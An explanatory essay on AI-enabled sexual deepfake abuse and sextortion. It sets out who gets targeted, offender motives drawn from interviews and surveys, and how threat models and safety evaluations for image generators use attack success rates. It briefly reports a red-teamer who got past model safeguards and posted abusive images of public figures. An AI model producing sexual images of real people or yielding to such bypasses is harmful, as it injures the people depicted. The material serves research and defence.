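# Why AI misuse harms some groups more than others, and what that means for threat models

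## Synthetic media abuse, victimology and threat models

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this material is harmless, but some people use AI to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, to blackmail people, or to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. These abuses harm some groups more than others. Who the victims are and how badly they suffer depend a good deal on what the offender wants. When companies that build AI systems try to foresee misuse and test their products against it, they make assumptions, often unstated, about who the victims will be.

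Between 2020 and 2022, Andrew Hayler, a Sydney bartender, posted photographs of women on a pornography website, encouraged other users to share fantasies about them, and superimposed some of the women's faces onto sexually explicit images. Mitchell's *Man jailed for sharing women's images on porn site* reports that he had 26 victims and knew all but two of them, including close friends, colleagues and housemates. One victim, Hannah, had once worked with him. An ABC Australia account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, calls the images deepfakes and describes how Hannah and her partner identified him. They realised that the pictures all came from private social media accounts, so the culprit had to be someone she knew, and they searched through the women's mutual friends until they found a single name.

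One night in February 2025, an anonymous sender texted Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, an AI-generated nude of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. His mother told Good Morning America that he paid part of the money and the sender replied that it was not enough. He died by suicide shortly afterwards. His parents first heard the word "sextortion" during the investigation into his death.

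The same software could have made the pictures in both cases, but the cases differ in almost every other way. Hayler told the court that he found it empowering to publish the women's names, and Mitchell mentions no demand for money. Hayler chose women he knew, and he boasted online that he knew where one of them lived. Several feared for their safety, and the judge found that the women had lost their sense of security and privacy, as well as the happy memories attached to the original photographs. Heacock's blackmailer wanted money and did not need to know him. The threat alone can harm a blackmail victim, even if no one else ever sees the picture.

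The useful defences differ too. Hayler's victims could identify him, so he could be prosecuted, and a court jailed him for nine years. American courts have begun to impose long sentences as well. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that combined real and AI-generated sexual images with threats of violence. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, also obliges websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. This helps a woman who discovers her picture on a website, but it does little for a boy threatened by a sender he cannot identify, over a picture that nobody has posted yet. He needs to have heard of the scam beforehand and to have someone he can turn to within the hour.

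### The main terms

A *sexual deepfake* is a synthetic nude or sexual image or video of an identifiable real person. *Sexual deepfake abuse* means making one, sharing one, or threatening to do either, without that person's consent. Laws can differ in which of these acts they prohibit. According to a New South Wales Parliament research paper, the Australian state of Victoria in 2022 prohibited producing, distributing and threatening to distribute intimate images of adults, including deepfakes. The paper describes Australia's 2024 federal offences as concerning the sending of sexual deepfakes over a service such as the internet. Someone who makes an image and keeps it may therefore commit an offence under Victorian law but not under the federal law.

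Newspapers often write "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) avoids the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies consent, and notes that "child pornography" has gone out of use for a similar reason. A sexual deepfake of a child is also child sexual abuse material.

*Image-based sexual abuse* is the wider category, which also includes real intimate images that someone takes, shares or threatens to share without consent. Researchers group fake and real images together because they cause some of the same harms. In Australia's first federal prosecution over adult deepfakes, the offender had turned a young woman's graduation photo into sexual material and spread it across several social media accounts. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), she told the court that the images were fake but their impact was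 "painfully real", and that she now feels sick whenever she sees the original photo. *Nudification* means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual one.

*Sextortion* means threatening to release sexual images, real or fake, unless the victim pays or complies. The demand in the Heacock case was for money, but it can also be for more images. The Australian news agency AAP reported on a man who made sexual composites from women's social media pictures, sent them to the women and threatened to publish them unless he received real nude images. He picked women he considered "easy targets" and pasted the same messages to many of them.

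*Voice cloning*, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, is used mostly for fraud. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a caller posing as a loved one. It also cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Voice-cloning fraud involves both the person whose voice is copied and the person who loses the money, whereas a sexual deepfake normally targets the person it depicts.

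### From celebrity face swaps to a single photograph

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the technique behind most current AI, with "fake". *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a user of the forum site Reddit coined it in 2017, and it first described sexual videos of celebrities. By that December, users were placing famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers, and the forum where they gathered had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to Ding and colleagues. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and many members moved to a site of their own. The software then took technical skill and gave uneven results. It worked best with many pictures of the target's face, so film stars were convenient subjects. In the 2020s developers released much stronger image generators, some of them "open-weight",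 meaning that anyone can download and modify the trained model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) links the spread of abuse to choices made by a few developers and by the platforms that host modified models. Others built simple apps and websites on such models, and according to Ding and colleagues, making a deepfake now takes one photograph and a few minutes. A classmate or colleague is therefore as easy to depict as an actress. In December 2025 users of a large social network generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with a general-purpose chatbot.

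### Victimology and blame

Victimology is the part of criminology that studies who the victims of crime are, how they come into contact with offenders, what injuries follow, and how police, courts and other people treat them afterwards. In the mid-twentieth century, some of its founders graded victims by how much they had supposedly contributed to the crime, and critics have long objected that this excuses offenders. The same suspicion still attaches to any study of why one person became a target and another did not.

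The question is still fair, because the answer is mostly about the offender. If burglars prefer houses with no lights on, that describes how they choose targets, and they are still guilty of the burglary. This kind of explanation identifies what made a crime more likely. Blaming the victim would also require that she had a duty to act otherwise and failed in it, and nobody has a duty to keep her graduation photo from her friends.

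Synthetic media make the distinction easier to see. When an offender spreads a real intimate image, bystanders sometimes ask why the victim took it or sent it. Hannah and the other women in Sydney had posted ordinary pictures on private accounts, and they were in danger because Hayler was among their friends. Heacock's father made a similar point about the blackmailers, who can generate any picture they want. Even so, Lazard and colleagues, who reviewed 64 articles from psychology and the social sciences, report that other people often stigmatise and blame victims of this abuse, and that some women respond by guarding what they do online. Ding and colleagues describe victims who withdraw from online spaces because they fear harassment. If the Sydney women had followed advice to post less, they would have given up a good deal, and Hayler would have kept the access he already had.

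Understanding how offenders choose victims helps schools, police forces and software companies know where to look. Criminologists have several theories of how offenders choose, which differ in how much weight they give to desire, opportunity and the offender's relationship with the victim.

### Threat models and safety evaluations

A *threat model* is a structured account of who might misuse a system, why, how, against whom and with what result. The term comes from computer security. A very simple threat model for a photo-editing product might describe a pupil with no technical skill who wants to make his friends laugh. He asks the product for a sexualised version of a classmate's picture and passes the result around, and the classmate stops coming to school. Each part suggests a possible response. Because the pupil lacks technical skill, a refusal by the product may well stop him, and the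 way the picture spreads means that teachers may hear of it before any website operator does.

Such an account lists motive and method separately, as Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) did in *Generative AI Misuse*, an analysis of about 200 media reports of misuse. They recorded the tactic and, where the reporting allowed, the actor's goal and target. In their scheme, the Sydney images would count as non-consensual intimate imagery, with harassment as the likely goal. The Heacock image would count as child sexual abuse material, with a goal close to their category of scam and fraud. Most of the misuse they found needed little technical expertise. They acknowledge that news reports favour dramatic cases, so their collection is a better guide to the kinds of misuse that occur than to how often each occurs.

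A *safety evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system or product gives harmful help or blocks it. Suppose that testers write 200 requests for sexual images of real people, submit them to the photo-editing product, and note each time whether it refuses. That is a safety evaluation. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the system fulfils:

attack success rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests submitted

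If the product fulfils 10 of the 200 requests, the rate is 5%. This measure is appealing largely because it is easy to compare between products and between versions of one product. But it depends on which requests the testers chose to write. The 5% alone doesn't show whether the ten failures involved film stars or schoolchildren, or how often real offenders make such requests.

### Exposure and severity

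*Exposure* is how likely a member of a group is to become a target, and *severity* is how much harm a victim suffers. A group can have high exposure but low severity, or the reverse.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had used AI to make non-consensual intimate images of them. That figure measures average exposure across all respondents, and it can be badly misleading about the risk from a particular offender. Hayler, for example, posed a considerable risk to his friends and colleagues but almost none to a woman he had never met.

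The same kind of attack harms some people more severely than others. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, told CBS News that it had received more than 500,000 reports of sextortion aimed at minors in a year. The FBI estimates that at least 20 young people have taken their own lives because of sextortion since 2021. These figures can't be combined into a death rate, because they cover different periods and reports are not the same as victims. They do show that a count of reports gives a frightening evening the same weight as a death. Counting images also misses some forms of harm. The OECD entry *Teacher Forced to Quit After Colleague Creates and Distributes Deepfake Pornography* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, describes a British case in which a primary school teacher left her job after a colleague circulated sexual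 deepfakes of her.

If severity could be put on a single scale, the two quantities would combine simply:

expected harm per member of a group = exposure × average severity among its victims

In a hypothetical year, offenders target 200 people in one group of 10,000 and 50 people in a second group of the same size, so exposure is 2% and 0.5%. If the average injury scores 1 in the first group and 6 in the second, total harm is 200 and 300. An agency that allocated help by number of incidents would send four fifths of it to the first group, although the second suffers more. If the average injury in the second group scored 3 instead, its total harm would be 150, and incident counts would at least rank the groups correctly. Real severity has no agreed scale, and Bengio and colleagues stress that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain scarce. The example is mainly useful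 for showing how large a difference in severity must be to change a decision.

Treating victims as interchangeable means giving every potential victim the same weight and protection, whoever the offender is and whatever he wants. Often this does no harm. A product that refuses every request for a sexual image of a real person protects Hannah and Elijah Heacock alike, and its developer doesn't need to know which of them an offender had in mind. Problems arise when the refusals are incomplete and somebody has to choose which requests to test, which reports to answer first, and whether to spend money on removing images or on warning teenagers. Dividing victims into groups can also cause mistakes. A plan built around the most common victim, an adult woman whose picture appears on a website, would have missed a boy whom a stranger blackmailed by text message. When does treating victims as interchangeable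 lead to wrong decisions, and when is it good enough?

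## How an offender's motive determines who is targeted

Crime in the United States rose sharply after the Second World War, even though incomes grew and poverty fell. *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, a 1979 paper by the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, attributed the rise to changes in daily life. More people spent the day away from home, which left houses empty, and shops sold more goods that were valuable and light enough to carry off. Their routine activity theory holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. The guardian can be a police officer, but a neighbour who happens to be at home is often enough.

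Cohen and Felson judged a target's suitability by its value, its visibility, how easily an offender could reach it, and its inertia, meaning whatever makes it hard to take, such as a refrigerator's weight or a person's ability to fight back. They deliberately set aside why people want to commit crimes and assumed a supply of willing offenders. That works well for stolen televisions, which nearly every thief wants for the same reason, but less well for crimes against people, because a person's suitability as a target depends on the offender's purpose. A man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend has no interest in humiliating her neighbour, and a blackmailer may not think either woman worth contacting.

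In 1996, David Finkelhor, a sociologist who studies crimes against children, and Nancy Asdigian argued that routine activity theory suited street crime by strangers but explained little about a child whose father hits him at home, since the child took no risk by being there. They proposed that some people face more danger because something about them fits what an offender wants or reacts to, and they called this fit target congruence. It can take three forms. *Vulnerability* is a trait, such as small size or isolation, that makes a person less able to resist or deter an attack. *Gratifiability* is having something the offender wants to obtain or use, such as money or, for a sexual offender, a body of the sex he desires. *Antagonism* is a quality that arouses the offender's anger, jealousy or contempt, as when bullies attack a boy because they think he is gay. Finkelhor and Asdigian tested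 the idea on a national survey of young Americans and found that measures of these traits helped to predict several kinds of assault, even after accounting for daily routines.

### One photograph, three offenders

Suppose an amateur football club posts a photo of its end-of-season dinner on a public page. It shows fifteen adults facing the camera, and the caption names them. Three men see it, and each is willing to make a sexual deepfake.

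Suppose a page lists a treasurer and fourteen other people, and one offender who views it is the treasurer's former boyfriend. She left him in the spring, and he wants her to suffer for it. He chose her out of antagonism before he opened the page, so the other fourteen are of no use to him, however attractive, rich or careless about privacy they are. He also knows whose opinion she cares about, so he can send what he makes with AI to her mother or her employer.

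A blackmailer in another country has no feelings about anyone at the dinner. He looks up the names and passes over people he cannot contact or whose friends he cannot see. He chooses the reserve goalkeeper, who is nineteen, has a public list of relatives and answers a stranger's message within a minute. The goalkeeper has savings the blackmailer wants, which makes him gratifiable, and his inexperience makes him vulnerable. If the goalkeeper blocks the account, the blackmailer loses very little by moving to the next name. The former boyfriend would not switch targets in this way, because his motive concerns one particular person.

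Suppose a football club's left back wants to make his teammates laugh with an AI-generated picture. A picture of a stranger would not be funny, so he needs someone everyone in the group chat knows, preferably someone unlikely to hit back. He picks a quiet midfielder whom the others already tease. Vulnerability and contempt both influence his choice, but he mainly wants a reaction from the other players.

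If the image generator refused, it would protect all three victims, but other defences would protect only some of them. A private account might lead the blackmailer to choose someone else, but it wouldn't stop the former boyfriend, who has hundreds of photographs of the treasurer on his phone, or the left back, who sat next to the midfielder at dinner. A warning about messages from strangers would help only the goalkeeper.

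### What AI changes in the theory

Cohen and Felson could take the supply of offenders as given partly because tools did little to make people want to offend. Synthetic media tools seem to create some of that desire. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* that easy-to-use software has given people who might otherwise never have committed this abuse both the ability and a reason to do so. One offender they interviewed spoke of wanting to see what was possible and of the "buzz" of finding that he could do it. Weak motives such as boredom matter more when people can act on them in a few minutes.

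AI has changed the suitability of targets even more. An offender who wanted to spread a real intimate picture of a particular woman first had to get one, so the danger came mainly from partners, former partners and people who could steal her files or trick her into giving them access. Now an ordinary photograph is enough, and the target has lost most of what Cohen and Felson call inertia. Because almost every offender can depict almost anybody, access no longer narrows the choice of target very much, and the offender's wishes narrow it instead. Anyone could become a victim, as Flynn and colleagues write, but motive is now a better guide to who is in danger than it was before. Some differences in access remain, since a blackmailer still needs a way to reach his victim and an avenger needs an audience that his victim cares about.

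Guarding against deepfakes also differs from guarding against burglary, because a burglar has to come to the house and a deepfake's maker never has to come near the person in it. Most of the victims in the Australian interviews learned of the images from the offender or from friends and relatives. Victims can't guard against something that happens on another person's phone, so guardianship falls to software companies, websites, and anyone who sees the image early. Döring and Le (2026) describe a study that applied routine activity theory to 134 opening posts on Reddit and sorted their writers into perpetrators, victims and bystanders. The bystanders often belonged to the perpetrator's own circle. One bystander had discovered that a boyfriend was making sexual deepfakes of the bystander's friends and family. Such a person could be a capable guardian, although Döring and Le note that some bystanders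 defend the perpetrator and blame the victim.

Criminal law is supposed to provide another kind of guardianship. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that people in countries with specific laws still reported committing and suffering this abuse, and concluded that such laws are inadequate as a deterrent. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a law can reduce offending without ending it. The Australian interviews show weak enforcement more clearly. None of the ten offenders had faced a legal penalty. Three victims had tried to report to the police, who took no action, and one of them was advised to change her phone number.

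### Four motives in the Australian interviews

In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten people who had committed sexual deepfake abuse and fifteen who had suffered it. Eight of the offenders were men and eleven of the victims were women. The interviewers asked offenders how they had picked the person in the image, and asked victims why they thought the offender had done it. A recruitment company recruited participants one by one from its research database, so nobody can check an offender's story against their own victim's.

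The researchers identified four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and reinforcement from peers. Victims and offenders both described harm and peer reinforcement, but only victims mentioned money and only offenders mentioned curiosity. This difference probably has more to do with what each group can see and is willing to say than with two different kinds of crime. A victim who receives a demand knows that the sender wants money, but can't see whether the sender was curious about the software. Active blackmailers are also unlikely to agree to a research interview for a small fee.

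Four victims described extortion, and all four had met someone online beforehand. A woman the researchers call Zainab had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook, and then received sexual deepfakes of herself with a threat to send them to her Facebook friends. In another call, someone tried to persuade a man called Lincoln to undress. He declined, and later found that the blackmailer had turned a shirtless picture from his Facebook page into a nude. He refused to pay, and at least one friend received the picture. Before AI, Lincoln's refusal to undress would probably have left the caller with nothing to threaten him with. Caution on camera is now a less reliable protection against being targeted.

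Offenders who wanted revenge chose their targets differently. In every case where Flynn and colleagues found a wish to cause harm, the target was a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned down a romantic approach. Eugene, whose boyfriend had cheated on him and left, made fake profiles of his ex on three dating apps and put sexual deepfakes in them. "I wouldn't do this to just anyone," he said. After a woman who worked for Jesse ended their relationship, he chose to send images to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. Stella's former partner circulated images of her when she was leaving him. She thought he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and keep control of her.

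Some people use deepfakes to hurt those who have rejected them, but twenty-five interviews can't rule out other pathways. Döring and Le point to the use of sexual deepfakes to shame women who are journalists, activists or politicians, and these offenders may never have met the women they attack. Antagonism explains both cases. The jilted man resents something that one woman did, while the political harasser resents a woman's public role and could just as well target another woman who holds one. Information about the private relationships of the woman he targets would therefore not reveal the danger to her.

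Curiosity is harder to connect with any particular victim, because a person who only wants to see whether the software works could use any face, including his own. Offenders over 35 mentioned curiosity especially often, and several of them compared the new tools with the technology of their youth. Flynn and colleagues conclude that curiosity was seldom the only motive. This seems right, because all ten offenders in the study had shared images as well as made them, and we would expect someone who was only curious to use whichever photograph was nearest and delete the result. Curiosity may explain why an offender opened the app, but not whose picture he used or why he shared it.

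### Approval and the choice of victim

Among the offenders who talked about their friends, the audience had a surprising amount of influence on whom they targeted. Luca made sexual images of male friends for their stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris depicted a male friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay", because he expected people to find it funny. A threat model that assumes offenders pick people they desire or resent would not easily explain either choice.

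Male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy began to develop in 1988, gives a fuller explanation. He argued that some men abuse women partly because their male friends make it seem normal. The friends may share advice, pressure a man who hangs back, or sympathise when he feels that a woman has challenged his authority. DeKeseredy and Schwartz (2016) extended the theory to intimate images in *Thinking sociologically about image-based sexual abuse*. They object to "gender-blind" explanations of this abuse because gender so strongly affects women's risk of harm from current and former male partners. The objection also applies to routine activity theory, whose three conditions fit theft equally well and don't explain why men would offend more often than women or why other men would approve.

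Louis, another offender in the Australian study, had shared both real and fake images. He called a real picture of a woman he had slept with "a trophy", and his friends gave him high fives for the conquest. When he shared a deepfake, they admired the workmanship and asked how he had done it. He was using the woman's image to display his skill. He insisted that the group were not "anti-women". Seven of the ten offenders had also abused real images, so for many of them the software added a new way to impress an audience they already had.

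Men may exaggerate their friends' influence in interviews to seem less responsible, so observing how they behave in groups is a useful check. *Doing gender* (Henry, Vowles and Beard, 2026), a digital ethnography, examined how users behaved on 47 websites where people shared intimate images without consent. It describes a homosocial practice, one that strengthens bonds between people of the same sex, in which users objectified women through shared rituals and gained standing in the group. This supports offenders' accounts of peer approval without relying on their explanations. However, the study concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, and people who post on these websites have already chosen to have an audience. It would miss men who make images alone or send them only to the woman they are blackmailing.

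Male peer support also explains only part of the offending, since two of Flynn's ten offenders were women. It does not by itself explain whether a man will depict a friend, a classmate or an actress, because that depends on whom his audience would recognise. Luca's friends laughed because they knew the groom. In a large online community, hardly anyone would know him, but most people would recognise a film star.

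*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of it lawful and depicting nobody in particular. The researchers recruited only from communities with rules against sexual deepfakes of real people, but three participants disclosed that they had made some. One of them said he had grown bored with pornography and wanted to try something new. He chose a celebrity partly because nobody in the community had yet made the means of depicting her, and he saw his work as a contribution. None of the usual risk factors would capture the fact that she became a target in part because other users had so far left her alone.

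Another of the three took a paid commission. His client supplied a folder of photographs of someone he did not know, and he never asked what became of the work. He did it for money, but the client chose the victim, for reasons we don't know. A creator who refused such work recalled a client who wanted sexual images of a relative, perhaps his mother or sister. When one person orders an image and another makes it, the customer's motive determines the target. A threat model that recorded only the maker's motive would group the paid commission with blackmail as financially motivated, although the person in the pictures may never have received a demand.

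The third was a professional red-teamer, paid by AI companies to find ways around their safeguards. He posted sexual images of public figures on social media and said he wanted people to know the models were unsafe. Mink and colleagues observe that his posts usually gave only the model's name, so anyone who came across one saw an abusive image with no warning. None of the three described wanting to hurt anyone. One later denied having made such images.

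### What larger surveys add

A few dozen interviews can't establish how common each motive is. Rebecca Umbach and others made the best attempt so far in a 2026 survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Döring and Le report that 3.2% of respondents said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake, and 18.0% had viewed one. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or to show off. Those who had shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke.

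| Motive the respondent acknowledged | Among people who made images | Among people who shared images |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the target's reputation | 22% | 26% |
| Financial gain | 12% | 20% |

These percentages are based on few people. In a sample of 7,231, a rate of 3.2% is about 231 offenders, and not all of them made images. The 12% who made them for money are therefore fewer than thirty respondents across three countries. The gap between 12% and 20% may be real, but it is too uncertain to base a budget on.

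The same survey found that offenders most often targeted current or former sexual partners, which is surprising given that experimenting and joking were popular explanations. People may experiment on whoever is closest, and they often already have a partner's photographs on their phone. Some of the experimenters may also have had a grudge. The rankings of motives and victims are separate, so they don't show which motive went with which victim. Flynn and colleagues found more abuse by friends and strangers than earlier research on real intimate images had, but they warn that their recruitment may have missed cases between partners.

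Respondents also reported sharing images of men more often than images of women, by 56% to 41%. Collections of sexual deepfakes on public websites, however, depict mostly women. The difference may arise because many respondents, like Luca, shared pictures of male friends as a joke in private group chats, where researchers don't count them. Reporting bias may also explain it, because a man may find it easier to admit to mocking a friend than to abusing a girlfriend.

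The potential audience is large, since more than five times as many people had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes as had made, shared or threatened to share them. Among men, 29% had viewed them, compared with 8% of women. Curiosity was again the leading reason, ahead of sexual gratification and amusement. Men more often felt amused or aroused, while women more often felt sad, disgusted with the creator or sorry for the person in the picture. An offender who wants approval can therefore expect a warmer reception from men, which fits the peer support theory well. A man who would never make an image himself may also help sustain demand for images of a particular celebrity by viewing them.

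Young people in Spain reported far more offending. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, analysed a survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29, in which 11.8% said they had made fake intimate content of someone close to them and 12.6% said they had shared some. The sample was younger than Umbach's and the wording was different, so the two rates are not comparable. Among men, 14% said they had made such content, compared with 10% of women, so offending was less exclusively male than the Australian interviews might suggest. The researchers were surprised that people aged 20 to 24 were more than twice as likely to say they had made it as those aged 16 to 19.

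Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido associate making images with fun and experimentation, and sharing them with profit or hostility. Umbach's survey weakly supports this pattern, since both money and the wish to ruin someone's reputation were more common motives among people who shared. But the Spanish evidence is limited. One set of questions was about why respondents thought people in general make this sort of content, so a young man who had made a deepfake and ticked "for fun" may have been describing himself, his friends, or something he had read. Another set was about offenders' own reasons, but it covered every kind of digital sexual violence in the survey, so an answer could refer to an act that didn't involve AI.

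The Spanish study is more useful as a warning against profiling offenders. It tested whether gender, age, education and sexual orientation predicted who had made images. Men were somewhat more likely to have done so than women when the other factors were held constant, but the whole model scored only 0.063 on a measure that reaches 1 for perfect prediction. These traits are therefore very weak predictors of who will do this. A person's relationship with a possible victim, which the model did not include, may well be a better predictor.

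### Excuses that look like motives

Offenders mostly know that other people would condemn what they do. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the excuses delinquents use to deal with this, which they called techniques of neutralization. An offender may deny that he was responsible, that anyone was hurt, or that the victim deserves sympathy. He may also attack his critics, or claim that he was serving a higher loyalty, such as his duty to his friends. Sykes and Matza argued that these excuses weaken the restraints that would normally hold him back, so he can offend and still think well of himself.

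Offenders in the Australian interviews used most of these justifications. Several stressed how easy the software had made it to create deepfakes, which shifts some of the responsibility to the tool. Malik accepted that a deepfake could compromise some people but said that in his case it was fine and "quite funny". Jesse called the images of his former partner "art". Flynn and colleagues found less evidence of offenders attacking their critics, though some thought it was oversensitive to use the word "abuse".

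An excuse can also influence whom offenders target. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to twenty people edited and circulated pictures of one member's former girlfriend, taken from her own subscription account. A couple of members raised concerns, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. It is easier to abuse someone whose complaint you have already dismissed, and people who sell sexual images are exposed to this reasoning more than most. But Deon gave his account afterwards, and the group might have chosen her because of the break-up and found the justification later.

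This is a serious problem for research on motives, because "It was a joke" and "I was only experimenting" are very good excuses as well as explanations. The motives at the top of Umbach's list are the ones that an offender can most comfortably admit, even to himself. The figures of 22% and 26% for offenders who acknowledged wanting to ruin someone's reputation are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Interviews in Australia and a survey in three countries both found curiosity and amusement, but their agreement doesn't help much, because they relied on what offenders chose to say, and people everywhere may give the same excuse.

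Victims often know very clearly what happened to them, but they have to guess at the offender's motive, so we can't simply rely on their accounts of it either. Emilia, whose images an acquaintance passed around, called it "a very stupid joke that went too far" and did not think he had meant to destroy her. Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing down the harm may be a way of coping with it, but she may also have been right about him.

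Some offenders have several motives, and these can change over time. Deon was interested in AI through his work and also wanted to take part in what his group was doing. A man might make an image of a colleague because he is attracted to her, show it to a friend because he is proud of it, and threaten to publish it six months later when she turns him down. Each step would count as a different motive on a questionnaire, but the victim is the same throughout, and he chose her because he was attracted to her.

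### Whether motive can be known well enough to model

A threat model requires knowing whether offenders with different aims pick different people and use different means. This is less demanding than establishing what one defendant intended, as a court must, and the evidence on it is fairly good. In the Australian interviews, the blackmailers began with people who had accepted contact from someone they met online, the avengers had one possible victim each, and the jokers picked people their friends would recognise. These differences do not depend on the offenders being truthful about their motives. Even if Idris secretly disliked the friend he depicted, the friend was still someone he knew, and the audience was still people they both knew.

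It is therefore safer to base a threat model on what an outsider can observe, and to treat motive as the likely explanation.

| Likely aim | What an outsider may be able to observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A demand for payment, or a paid order for images | Who chose the victim, if one person made the image for another |
| Causing harm | A recent break-up or rejection; images sent to the victim's family or workplace | Whether the offender would admit to it |
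| Peer approval | A group chat or forum whose members recognise the victim | Whether a grudge lies behind the joke |
| Curiosity | A request to an image generator, with no sharing afterwards | Whether he intends to share the image later |

Cases in the last row are especially hard to study, because researchers rarely find out about someone who makes an image and tells nobody. The company that runs the image generator may have the only record of it.

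The evidence does not support a reliable estimate of how much abuse each motive causes. Whether that matters depends on the decision the estimate is used for. Suppose 100 offenders each have one victim, and a new safeguard stops 80% of those who are merely curious but only 20% of those who want revenge, because the vengeful try harder to get round it. If a survey classifies 70 offenders as curious and 30 as vengeful, the safeguard should prevent 56 + 6 = 62 cases. But if 30 of those 70 were hiding a grudge, the true numbers are 40 and 60, and the safeguard prevents 32 + 12 = 44. It is still well worth having, and a developer who adopted it because of the survey made no mistake. However, the number of revenge victims it fails to protect is 48, not 24. Anyone who used the survey to decide how much help to set aside for people leaving abusive partners would have provided half of what they needed.

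## Why most sexual deepfakes found online depict women

Jokes like Luca's stag-party T-shirts are meant for a few friends, but most of the images researchers count are on public websites, where people post for viewers who have never met the person pictured. Nearly all the victims on those sites are women. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* repeats a common estimate that women are the victims in 99% of cases. The exact figure depends on where researchers look, but they keep finding a very large imbalance on public sites.

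### An audience for pictures of women

Sexual deepfakes have a mostly male audience, large enough to sustain several active forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured activity on three forums that carry this material. On one, about 12,000 people had posted to the section for fakes, more than six times as many as had posted to the best-known site devoted to sexual deepfakes.

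That site, the audience's main meeting place, shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. To find out whether the abuse declined, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used posting in the forums' other pornographic sections to estimate how many deepfake posts would have appeared anyway. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and requests for new images increased, which shows that the audience remained active. On one forum the rise had begun before the closure, so the closure can't explain all of it. The measurements stopped in September 2025, before the Act's 48-hour removal rule applied to websites, so they don't show how enforcing the law would affect the abuse.

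An audience can also reward the people who make deepfakes for it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 4chan, an anonymous forum site where some users ask for sexual deepfakes and others make them. It identifies 61 prolific makers who posted under a recognisable name and produced about a fifth of the material in the study. Some seemed to enjoy the reputation this gave them, and some used their free images to advertise paid work. Requests peaked when the most active of these makers opened a new thread, so the makers were also increasing demand.

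Spectators wanted to look at women and shame them before AI existed, and this continued as the technology changed. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes how spectators used identifying details to work out who the women in sexual images were. Later, offenders in encrypted chatrooms blackmailed victims into producing material on command. With image generators, offenders no longer needed the victim to do anything.

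### Ready-made models of particular women

A general image generator may be unable to produce a likeness of a particular person, so some users train small add-on models on pictures of one person and share them. Anyone who downloads such a model can make any number of images of that person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) labelled 2,083 of these models on two public repositories and judged that 96% depicted women. On the repository that hosted most of them, models of women received 98% of the downloads. In a larger collection of models labelled as celebrities, they found one of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

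A model of an actress may not be meant for making sexual pictures of her. The larger repository prohibits suggestive images of real people, and few of the models had openly sexual names. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted paid requests for likenesses of real people and found 289 of women, 31 of men and one of a non-binary person. Only 24 of these requests were openly sexual. Some customers may have wanted harmless portraits, and others may have hidden a sexual purpose to stay within the rules.

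In the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by looking separately at models whose publishers described them as sexual. They found 864 built to depict a particular person, and 98.6% of those depicted women. Most of the sexual models shared on the forum had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still available elsewhere.

These models affect who becomes a victim next. Once someone has made a model of an actress, other users can easily depict her, and some will pick her because the model already exists. The generators themselves may also be biased. Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which image generators sexualised women more often than men.

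### Why ordinary victims are harder to see

Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from a 4chan board where users post requests. They used software to separate celebrities from everyone else, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the deepfakes, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. Their share of requests was even higher, at about three quarters.

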